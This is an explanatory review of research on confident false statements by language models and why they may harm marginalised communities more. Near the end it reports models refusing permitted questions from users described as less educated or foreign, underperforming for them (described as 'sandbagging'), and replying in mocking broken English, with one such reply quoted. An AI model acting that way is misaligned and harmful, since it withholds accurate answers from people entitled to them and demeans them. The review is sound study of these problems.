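# Confident false statements by language models and the harm they do to marginalised communities

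## The claim and the terms it needs

Language models are computer systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people ask these chatbots about subjects such as illness, law, money and history. Some of the replies are false, and a false reply often reads exactly like a true one. Since 2021, several researchers have argued that false replies do the most harm to marginalised communities, meaning groups with less power, money, legal protection or public voice than others in their society. The argument covers both members of these groups who get a wrong answer to a question and groups that a chatbot describes wrongly to someone else.

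The claim holds only if several separate things go badly for the same people. Models might err more often on what these people ask. The people might believe the errors more readily, have fewer ways to check them, lose more when they act on them, or wait longer for a correction. Each of these is an empirical question that could be answered either way. For example, some marginalised groups may well trust chatbots less than other people do, which would make them less likely to believe the errors.

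### Models, hallucinations and expertise

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, define a language model as a machine-learning model that represents a probability distribution over sequences of text. For a sequence of words w₁ to w_T the usual form is

p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Software picks a word from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Training raises the probability of sequences that occur in the training text, and the formula has no term for whether they are true. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", which may then give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", even if that is false and both training sentences are true. Developers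 later adjust the model towards answers that people or scoring rules prefer (post-training), which changes how often it produces falsehoods but does not eliminate them.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it was known. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in the autumn.

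Kalai and colleagues also mention a common rival definition, under which a hallucination is output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The choice of definition matters more here than it does for most purposes. Suppose old medical textbooks in the training data repeat a discredited belief about Black patients' bodies, and a chatbot passes it on. The statement is grounded in the training data, so it is not a hallucination under the rival definition. It is still plausible and false, and a patient who acts on it is no better off because it came from a textbook. Merriam-Webster's definition, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes, is broader still and includes responses that are misleading without being false. This matters because an answer can do harm by leaving out an important fact.

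The American standards agency NIST prefers the word "confabulation", which its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines as confidently stated but false content "by which users may be misled or deceived". The framework also notes a complaint that "hallucination" makes software sound human. The mention of users is the more useful part of the definition because, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out, most schemes for sorting hallucinations only compare the text with some reference. They therefore give the same label to a hedged falsehood that a reader notices and dismisses as to a confident one that the reader acts on.

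The effect on the reader therefore needs a second term, the illusion of expertise, which is the impression, drawn from how an answer is worded, that its source has knowledge it lacks. A hallucination can occur without this illusion if the reader is suspicious. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of model output, and their lead author, Mark Steyvers, calls the difference between what models know and what people think models know the "calibration gap". It is less clear how much of that overestimate comes from wording. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, lists fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone as likely reasons why people believe hallucinations, but describes this persuasiveness as speculative and in need of testing.

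### Which groups count

Who belongs to a marginalised community depends on the place. Weidinger and colleagues point to caste, which structures discrimination in India but not globally. They also point to social class and educational background, which show in a person's writing but which anti-discrimination law typically doesn't protect. Most early tests of bias in language models started from categories such as race and gender as Americans understand them, so a test that finds no gap between Black and white Americans provides very little evidence about bias against Dalits in Bihar.

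"Poorly documented" and "marginalised" also mean different things. Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is not marginalised, yet a leading model produced three false birthdays for him. Javanese has more than 80 million speakers, yet Weidinger and colleagues could still cite it in 2021 as a language for which nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data. Models tend to make errors where there is little text. There is often little text about marginalised people or in their languages, partly because they are marginalised, but how often poor documentation and marginalisation coincide should be measured for each group and each kind of fact.

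### False to a group, false about a group

A chatbot can make a false statement to a member of a group, about a group, or both. If a Swahili speaker asks how much of a medicine to give a child and gets the wrong dose, the statement is made to a member of a group, but its content has nothing to do with Swahili speakers. A student in Ohio who asks about Kurdish history and is told of an uprising that never happened gets a false statement about a group, even if no Kurds are involved in the conversation. A false answer to a Kurdish student's question about the history of Kurdistan is both.

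Weidinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a model's performance on language used "by" a group, such as Swahili, and on content "about" a group, such as Kurdish history. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), a template for documenting what can go wrong with a model, also lists harm to readers separately from harm to outside groups. The distinction matters for evidence because a survey of how far Black Americans trust chatbots bears on what happens when Black Americans ask them questions, but not on what other people come to believe about Black Americans.

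The damage can be allocational harm, in which a group gets less of something useful, or representational harm, in which a text depicts a group falsely, demeaningly or not at all. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) applies the first term to resources, opportunities and services, and gives loans and jobs as examples. Correct information belongs on that list too, since a person who gets the wrong filing deadline has received a worse service than a person who gets the right one. Some researchers would instead call this quality-of-service harm, a separate category in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) for systems that perform worse for some users. The choice of category makes little difference to the argument. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts stereotypes, cultural misrepresentation and erasure as representational harms,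 and adds flattening, in which a model portrays a varied group as if all its members were alike.

The distinction between false statements to a group and false statements about it only roughly matches the distinction between allocational and representational harm. A false statement about a group can also cause allocational harm, because an employer or a loan officer who believes it may deny a member of the group a job or a loan.

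### Where the claim came from

The 2021 report by Weidinger and colleagues is the usual starting point. Its 23 authors all worked at or with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and did the work between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, well before ChatGPT. The report lists 21 risks in six areas and marks each one "observed" or "anticipated". Weidinger and colleagues reworked the list in a follow-up paper, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of published AI risks, used that later version as its starting framework, partly because it and its related papers were among the most cited in the repository's review.

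Most of the claim comes from three of its entries. One is about models performing worse for some languages and social groups. Weidinger and colleagues write there that these groups are typically those that have "historically been oppressed or marginalised". Much of their evidence came from related technologies. Commercial speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft worked less well for speakers of African American English than for white Americans, and language classifiers misread African Americans' tweets more often. For large language models themselves, their table of evidence lists one study under this heading, which found that GPT models and T5 did better in English than in other languages.

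The entry on false or misleading information explains why models produce falsehoods and whose truths they can leave out. GPT-3, the leading model of the time, tended to give common names where a rare one was correct, so it might answer "America" when the right answer was a town in Namibia. Similarly, a widespread account of a historical event can displace a correct but rarer one, particularly when the people who hold the rarer account passed it on by word of mouth or wrote it in a small language. The entry also makes the point, often repeated by others, that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right 50% of the time, because people will come to rely on it.

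The entry on material harm deals with medicine and law. A wrong dose can injure someone, and wrong advice about which drugs or weapons are legal to own can lead someone to break the law. The evidence in the table was slight, a single news report about medical practitioners who tested a GPT-3 chatbot with an invented patient and received a reply encouraging suicide. Weidinger and colleagues marked the risk as "observed", but with no real patient, the report showed a dangerous output and not an injury. The entry also does not mention marginalised groups. Overreliance, meaning that people act on a model's answer when it is wrong, is in a different area of the taxonomy and is labelled only "anticipated".

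The parts of the claim were all available in 2021, but separately. In March of that year, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that web text underrepresents marginalised people at every stage from posting to filtering, and that readers find meaning and intent in fluent text that has neither.

"How AI can distort human beliefs", a two-page article published in *Science* in June 2023, combined the parts. The psychologist Celeste Kidd wrote it with Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation, who also co-wrote the taxonomy with 22 others. Their argument rests on three premises from the psychology of belief.

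People form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when they judge a source to be confident and knowledgeable. Kidd and Birhane trace this to early childhood, citing a 2001 experiment in which children learned better from someone who claimed to know the subject. Human speakers show doubt through pauses, corrections and phrases like "I think". Kidd and Birhane wrote that chatbots gave no such signals.

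Research from 2022 also found that the more often people encountered a false statement, the more they believed it, even when it contradicted something they already knew. Kidd and Birhane expected exposure to false statements to grow as companies built models into search engines and phones, and as model output entered the training text of later models.

The third premise concerns timing. People ask questions when they are unsure, which is when they are most open to a new belief. An answer settles their uncertainty whether or not it is correct. They then become less curious and give later evidence less weight, so a false belief is harder to correct than it was to create.

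Kidd and Birhane's conclusion is a reasonable inference from these respectable findings, but they ran no experiment and measured no model's effect on anyone. They implicitly acknowledged this by calling for studies of how much users think these systems know and how far they trust the output. All three premises are also about people in general, and would apply equally to a tenured professor in Boston and an undocumented farm worker. The unequal burden enters separately, in a sentence near the end which states that fabrications and stereotypes disproportionately affect marginalised populations. The article has earlier references that support the point about stereotypes, but the sentence has no citation for the point about fabrications.

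The premise about repetition has more force for false statements about groups than for one-off inventions, because it needs the same falsehood to recur. A stereotype or a popular medical myth may well turn up in answer after answer, whereas a model asked for someone's birthday three times may give three different dates. The remark about confidence is out of date. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older, o4-mini, declined to give a specific answer 1% of the time and was wrong on 75% of the questions. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time and was wrong on 26%. Models can evidently decline to answer now, but when the newer one did answer, it was still wrong slightly more often than right (26 of every 48 answers).

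### How the parts multiply

NIST treats risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. Splitting that probability into its steps gives the following formula. It comes from no published study, and its only purpose is bookkeeping:

expected loss per question = p(false) × p(believed and acted on) × cost × p(not caught in time)

Each probability after the first depends on the step before it. The second is the share of false answers that the reader believes and acts on, and the last is the share of those mistakes that nobody catches before they do damage. Cost is the loss from a mistake that nobody catches in time, in money or any other unit. The numbers below are invented.

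| | Group A | Group B | Group B, half as ready to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(false) | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| p(believed and acted on) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| cost | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| p(not caught in time) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| expected loss per question | 5 | 30 | 15 |

Each gap between A and B is modest, but multiplied together they make B's loss six times A's. Group B gets 1.5 times as many errors, fails to catch twice the share of them, and loses twice as much from each one that it acts on and doesn't catch. If distrust makes B's members half as ready to believe what they read, their loss halves but is still three times A's. To bring it level with A's, they would have to act on only about one false answer in twelve. Because these numbers are invented, they can't show whether the gaps are real, and for a particular group any of the ratios might be one or less.

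The formula can also be used to check the remark about the model that is right 99% of the time. Its error rate is one fiftieth of the other model's, so for it to do more harm per question, the other three factors would together have to be more than fifty times as large. That could happen if people barely believe the bad model or ask it only trivial questions, but such a large difference seems unlikely. The formula measures only loss per question, however, and the remark is more plausible for total harm because people ask far more questions of a system they trust.

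The formula also ignores the benefit of correct answers. NIST notes that harm presupposes a baseline of how the person would have fared otherwise, and for someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to a fallible chatbot may be a worse source or none. The wary version of group B also does less well than the table suggests, because people who are half as ready to act on false answers will probably act on fewer true ones too. The formula omits non-answers as well. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate lower performance with an invented exchange in which a model is asked whether dolphins are fish or mammals. It replies "I do not know the answer" when asked in Czech but gives a full explanation when asked in English. The formula counts no harm to the Czech speaker, because the reply contained no false statement.

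Representational harm fits badly for a different reason, since no one has to act on the text for the harm to occur. According to Bender and colleagues, people who read demeaning text about their own group may suffer psychological harm immediately, while other readers may have a stereotype confirmed, which can affect how they treat people for years. The harm can't be tied to a single decision, and there is no moment when someone catches the error in time.

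Finally, the formula assumes that the person who believes the answer is also the person it harms. Bender and colleagues describe a case where a false answer harmed someone else. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and machine translation turned it into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested him. The translation was fluent, and readers without Arabic could not tell that it was wrong without asking someone like the man himself, who was not the one reading it.

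## Why errors are more common about poorly documented people, places and languages

The first factor in the formula for expected loss is the probability that an answer is false. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on that probability for base models, which have learned from their training text but have not yet gone through post-training. The limit depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. This is a good reason to expect more errors about groups that few people have written about, although the proof itself does not concern groups of people.

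### Producing true statements and recognising them

The proof shows that producing true statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true. A model that almost always produces true statements must assign high probability to them and very little to false ones, so anyone could use its probabilities to tell the two apart. A model whose probabilities separate true statements from false ones poorly will therefore also produce false statements.

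To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| as the number of texts in each. They then construct a test. Half of its items come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are random picks from E. An item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an "error" otherwise. For any base model,

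err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that this procedure misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts per error. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.005.
- δ measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold of 1/|E| and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up.

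The inequality follows from the two ways of failing the test. Errors can be above the threshold, in which case each adds more than 1/|E| to err. Valid texts can also be at or below it. If such texts make up a fifth of the training distribution, a calibrated model places about a fifth of its own probability on texts at or below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of failure can occur in only half of the test.

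Training usually makes δ small. If δ were large, the model could fit the training text better by multiplying the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by a constant, and training tends to find such simple improvements. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards.

The limit does not make hallucinations inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer questions from a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. But it would imitate the training text very poorly, and base models learn to imitate that text.

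### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name to a birthday. For arbitrary facts like this one, Kalai and colleagues derive a floor from something easier to count, the singleton rate:

sr = |S|/N

N is the number of training examples, and S is the set of questions that exactly one of those examples answers. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a base model then satisfies

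err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If there are many possible wrong answers, N is very large and the model is well calibrated, the last three terms almost vanish. The error rate is then at least about the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

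By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that appear exactly once in a large sample (singletons) is roughly the probability that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it. A calibrated model will still give dates for the missing ones, because the training text usually gives dates, and nearly all of them will be wrong. Einstein's birthday, by contrast, appears so often that large models seldom get it wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model's error rate can get close to the singleton rate, so the singleton rate is not far below the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

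In an example with invented numbers, 50 of every 1,000 birthday mentions in group A are the only mention of that person's birthday, compared with 400 of every 1,000 in group B. If the body of text is very large, the floors are about 5% for group A and 40% for group B. The text has to be large because the term with N is about 2.4 when N is 1,000, which would put both floors below zero. With 100 million mentions per group, that term falls to about 0.015, and the floors for a perfectly calibrated model are about 3% and 38%.

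Applying the bound to each group separately is an inference, because the theorem guarantees only a floor of about 22.5% for both groups together if they have the same number of mentions. A separate floor for each group requires the model to be calibrated within each group, but a model could be calibrated overall while being overconfident about group B and underconfident about group A. The facts also have to be arbitrary. Birthdays meet this condition better than birthplaces, because a surname often provides some information about a person's birthplace but none about their birthday.

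The bound also assumes that people ask about facts as often as the training text mentions them, so it is probably too low for the least documented groups. A village whose history nobody wrote down contributes no singletons, yet its residents may well ask about it. However, the bound applies only to base models. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, and retrieval can supply facts that the training text lacked.

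### Why guessing survives post-training

Models often guess even after post-training, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

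Suppose a model faces 100 obscure questions, and its best guess is right 10% of the time. If it guesses, it scores 10 points and gives 90 false answers. If it abstains, it gives no false answers but scores zero, so it ranks lower. On 100 easy questions where the best guess is right 99% of the time, guessing produces one false answer. The scoring rule is the same for every subject, but most of the false answers it encourages are about poorly documented ones.

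Different scoring rules could remove this incentive. Even so, a model that abstains whenever it is unsure will abstain more often on questions about group B, so part of the gap in false answers will become a gap in unanswered questions.

### From rare facts to marginalised groups

A model can lose a rare fact even if the fact is in the training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews how this happens. Each mention of a fact adjusts the model slightly, so a rare fact has little effect, and later text can undo it. A generic guess also often fits the training text better than a specific one, so a model may describe someone born in 18th-century France as a peasant. Many systems also discard the least probable words before they pick the next one, and the correct name of an obscure person may be among the discarded words.

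These errors depend on how often something appears in text, and *Cracking the Code of Cascading Disparity Towards Marginalized Communities* (Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh, 2024) connects this to who has power. It defines "hallucination disparity" as a higher likelihood of fabricated output for marginalised communities because of limitations in the data. The paper argues that exclusion leaves these communities with few and often misleading records, so the model forms an oversimplified internal representation of them, is less certain about what to say, and fills the gaps with invented details.

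This argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper with no measurements of its own. The evidence it cites for hallucinations comes mostly from machine translation and image translation, where systems fabricated more on material unlike their training data. The definition of a hallucination disparity also includes unequal documentation as the cause, so if models hallucinated more about one of two equally well documented groups, the gap would not count. It seems better to measure the gap before asking what causes it.

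### Gaps between places

When a model doesn't answer a question about a place correctly, it may have given a false answer or none at all. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) partly separates the two. The study gave three models 600 statements from the news, 100 from each of six regions. Half were true statements from leading news outlets in the region, and half were false claims that the news agency AFP had debunked. The models had to label each statement "true", "false" or "unclear" without looking anything up.

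| | Right, Africa (of 100) | Right, North America (of 100) | Wrong, all regions (of 600) | "Unclear", all regions (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 75 | 26 | 184 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 | 97 | 42 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 67 | 96 | 100 | 7 |

GPT-4o ranks worst of the three models because Coelho and colleagues count "unclear" as a mistake. It gave only 26 wrong verdicts across all regions, so at least 31 of its 57 failures on African statements must have been "unclear" answers. Llama 3.3 failed on 33 African statements but answered "unclear" only seven times in total, so at least 26 of those failures were wrong verdicts. It gave at most 4 wrong verdicts on North American statements, so the regional gap, at least six to one, is in false verdicts and not just non-answers. Of Llama's 100 wrong verdicts, 89 rated a false claim as true.

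When the researchers supplied the relevant news article, all three models judged at least 97% of the statements correctly in every region. The models could evidently understand the statements about Africa but lacked the knowledge to judge them without it. The African statements may have been more obscure than the North American ones, but we would expect that from the account of rare facts.

These models date from 2024. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of its 9,045 questions has a list of three to ten items as its answer, such as the songs by one singer that were nominated for a certain award. The score falls when a model leaves out a correct item or adds a wrong one. GPT-5.4 got the highest score without extended reasoning, 36.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7% with it.

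Models of every family and size did worst on questions about Africa and Asia, and best on questions about the Americas and Europe. Every model the researchers compared also did better on timeless facts than on facts tied to particular years, probably because the dated facts appear less often in the training text. Most models scored higher on South America than on any other region outside the United States, which suggests that scores do not simply follow wealth, although South America makes up only a small part of the test.

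ListQA is better evidence about missing knowledge than about false statements, because models lose points for omitting items as well as for wrong ones, and get none for abstaining. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine of the models the Wikipedia page with the answer, their scores rose by 34 to 65 points. The test may also understate the gap between regions. All the questions are in English and come from Wikipedia tables on popular topics, so the test leaves out anything not in such a table. About 78% of the questions are about North America, so a model could do badly on questions about Africa without much effect on its overall score.

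### Notable women and men

Gender can help show whether errors follow marginalisation or poor documentation, because some women are better documented than comparable men. In *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name the winners of acting Oscars and Nobel Prizes and the founders of start-ups. The table gives the share of people the models failed to name, with randomness at its lowest setting.

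| | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar winners | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel laureates | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Start-up founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |

GPT-3.5 did worse on women than on men among Oscar winners, but better on women among Nobel laureates. Rhue and colleagues also counted Google search results for each winner. Women with an Oscar had 17% fewer results than men with one, while women with a Nobel Prize had 260% more than male laureates. In both cases, the model did worse on the less documented group. These gaps had mostly closed in GPT-4.

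The results for founders show why a single error rate can mislead. GPT-4 missed fewer women than men, but it gave a wrong name more often when the founder was a woman and abstained more often when the founder was a man. These figures are less certain than those for the prize winners because the researchers inferred the founders' gender from their first names.

GPT-4's mistakes could also make women look more prominent than they are. It named women too often among physics laureates, but only because it kept naming Marie Curie in place of less famous laureates.

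### Gaps between languages

The language of a question can matter as well as its subject, but the evidence conflicts. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no link between hallucination rates and the amount of digital text in a language. They put 51,133 questions in 30 languages to eleven open models with at most 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They used a separate model to detect hallucinated tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The average rate ranged from 7% to 12% of tokens across models. By language, the rate was lowest in Sindhi (5.8%), which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest in Hebrew (16.8%).

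Two other studies did find that models make more errors in low-resource languages. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, asked six open models for biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. They translated the answers into English, split them into single claims and had another model check each claim against the English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 71.8% of the claims in English answers, but only 47.6% of those in low-resource languages such as Tamil and Swahili.

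*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) gave five open models a Wikipedia passage and a question about it. Depending on the model, 1% to 7% of the English answers and 18% to 60% of the Icelandic answers contained something the passage did not support. The benchmark tests whether a model's answers stay within a supplied text, not its general knowledge.

Answer length explains part of the disagreement between the studies. In the study by Chataigner and colleagues, English biographies contained 82 facts on average, and those in low-resource languages contained 34. Multiplying these numbers by the shares of unsupported facts gives about 23 unsupported facts in an English biography and about 18 in a low-resource one. English biographies therefore contain more unsupported facts, but these make up a much smaller share of the total. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues likewise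 found more hallucinated tokens in languages with a lot of digital text, because the answers were longer. But both studies also report rates adjusted for length, and those still disagree. The scoring of the biographies, which penalises answers with fewer than ten facts, may explain a small part of this.

The choice of questions is probably more important. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same people in every language. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues took their questions from each language's Wikipedia, using only articles above a minimum length and number of edits. In a small Wikipedia, the articles that pass this filter may be mostly about well-known subjects, which would make the questions easier.

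The detector could also hide a gap. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues correct for its mistakes with the formula

rate = (P × H) / (R × N)

H is the number of tokens that the detector flags, and N is the number of all tokens. P (precision) is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and R (recall) is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens in one language, with P at 0.6 and R at 0.5. The estimated hallucination rate is 12%. If the detector in fact flags only a quarter of the hallucinated tokens in that language, the true rate is 24%.

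The researchers had human labels for only five languages, all high-resource: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For the other 25, they estimated P and R from errors that GPT-4 had inserted on purpose. The two kinds of estimate agreed well in the five languages (a correlation of 0.83), but this is weak evidence that they would agree in a low-resource language such as Sindhi. If the detector misses natural errors more often than artificial ones in low-resource languages, the method underestimates their error rates.

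Detector errors can also exaggerate a gap. Thoresen and Smart warn that their detector may raise more false alarms in low-resource languages. Models split words in these languages into more tokens, and each token is another chance for a false alarm. The checks on the biographies have a similar problem, since the checking model sometimes failed to mark facts as supported even when it compared the English Wikipedia with itself.

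Model size is a less likely explanation for the conflict. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested only small models, but small models can still show a gap between languages. In Thoresen and Smart's study, the smallest model had the widest gap, with unsupported content in 7% of English answers and 60% of Icelandic ones. The four larger models had unsupported content in 1% to 3% of English answers and 18% to 27% of Icelandic ones.

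A gap between languages seems more likely than not. The biographies are the best evidence for it, because they cover the same people in every language, so a difference in subject cannot explain the result. They also suggest that the model sometimes has the facts but they are harder to retrieve in a low-resource language. Writing the request in English while asking for an answer in such a language raised the share of supported facts from 47.6% to 56.9%. But all three studies used open models, and the gap may well be narrower in the leading commercial models of 2026.

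A difference in error rates between languages is not always a difference between marginalised people and others. Icelandic has little digital text because it has few speakers, but it is the main language of a rich country, and most of its speakers can ask the same question in English, which many speakers of Tamil or Swahili cannot do.

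## How signs of who is asking change the answer

Two people can ask a model the same question in the same language and get different answers. The answer depends on everything in the prompt, so a remark about the user's schooling can change the answer to a question about nuclear physics. Dialect, spelling and earlier parts of the conversation can also change it. If such signs make answers worse for marginalised people, these people will get more errors even on well-documented subjects such as school science.

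### The biography experiment

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 multiple-choice questions from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They put a short first-person biography before each question and compared the results with those for the question alone.

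The main experiment used four invented people. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is imperfect. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, had little schooling and fixes old cars. Alexei, from a Russian village, also had little schooling and writes broken English.

On TruthfulQA, all three models gave significantly fewer right answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers than with no biography. The results on SciQ were weaker. Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, Llama's drop was significant only for non-native speakers and only at the loose threshold of p < 0.1, and GPT-4's small drops were not significant. Overall, the largest drop was for Alexei, who is both less educated and a non-native speaker.

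These four people differ in much more than education and fluency, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies that differ only in education. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
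| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's SciQ score fell much further when the user was both less educated and Iranian than when only one of these was true. Compared with its score for the educated American, Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American, no lower for the educated Iranian, and almost 25 points lower for the less educated Iranian.

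GPT-4 showed no significant differences here, and Llama's scores did not track the user's education. On SciQ, Llama did worse with every biography than with none, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, it did better with every biography than with none. Its score also depended heavily on the particular biography. With two other biographies of highly educated Americans, adapted from those of real PhD students, Llama got about 90% on SciQ instead of 67%. Some of the apparent effect of identity probably comes from adding any extra text to the prompt.

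A third experiment used the adapted biographies to test the effect of country of origin. Claude did significantly worse on both tests for highly educated Iranians, but on TruthfulQA it did better for highly educated Chinese users than with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama showed almost no differences between countries. When the same people were described as less educated, all three models did significantly worse on SciQ for every user, including the Americans. GPT-4's error rate rose from 3.8% to about 6.3%, a larger effect than one would expect from its results for the matched pairs.

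### Refusals and mock dialect

Some of Claude's failures were refusals rather than false answers. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when it was given no biography of the user. Neither having less education nor being foreign had this effect alone. Claude refused 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77% from highly educated foreigners.

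Across the five less educated Iranian and Chinese biographies in the second and third experiments, Claude's accuracy averaged about 11 points lower than with no biography, and its refusal rate for less educated foreigners was about 7 points higher. Refusals could therefore explain up to about two thirds of the lost accuracy, and false answers would explain the rest. This estimate is rough because the refusal rate probably also covers Alexei. GPT-4 and Llama refused these users no more often than they did with no biography, so nearly all of their lost accuracy came from false answers.

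Claude refused to discuss some subjects only with certain users. It told a less educated Russian user that it was not comfortable discussing bombs and suggested fishing or folk music instead. When the prompt included no user biography, it correctly answered that nuclear bombs release more of their energy as heat. It also refused less educated foreign users' questions about ovulation, nuclear power and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

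When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users, and in less than 1% of those to highly educated users. One reply to a question about investing began with a stage direction about speaking "simple, broken English" and continued, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters."

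That reply reads as if Claude took the biography for a role it should play. Several other examples also use the voice of the person in the biography, and some give the right answer, such as that the water cycle never ends. The mockery may therefore come partly from the experiment's format, which does not separate the biography from the question. It would still demean a real user, so it is a representational harm even when the answer is correct.

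### Possible causes

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggested several causes but did not test them. One is prejudice in the training text. Psychologists have found that native English speakers tend to judge non-native speakers as less intelligent, competent and trustworthy, and a model could learn the same association from that text.

Another possible cause is the human ratings used in post-training. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. This could happen only if the model's input showed how educated the rater was, and it is unclear how often it did.

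Post-training could also explain the refusals. Kabbara told MIT News (2026) that it might encourage models to withhold information from certain users to avoid misinforming them. In one refusal, Claude's response was that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

The idea about raters goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which called the behaviour "sandbagging". Perez and colleagues put biographies of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users before TruthfulQA questions, and the models' answers included more misconceptions when the user was described as "very uneducated". A difference in accuracy can't show that a model can produce the right answer but withholds it, which is what "sandbagging" implies. The models they tested were not public, and they did not report scores without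 a biography.

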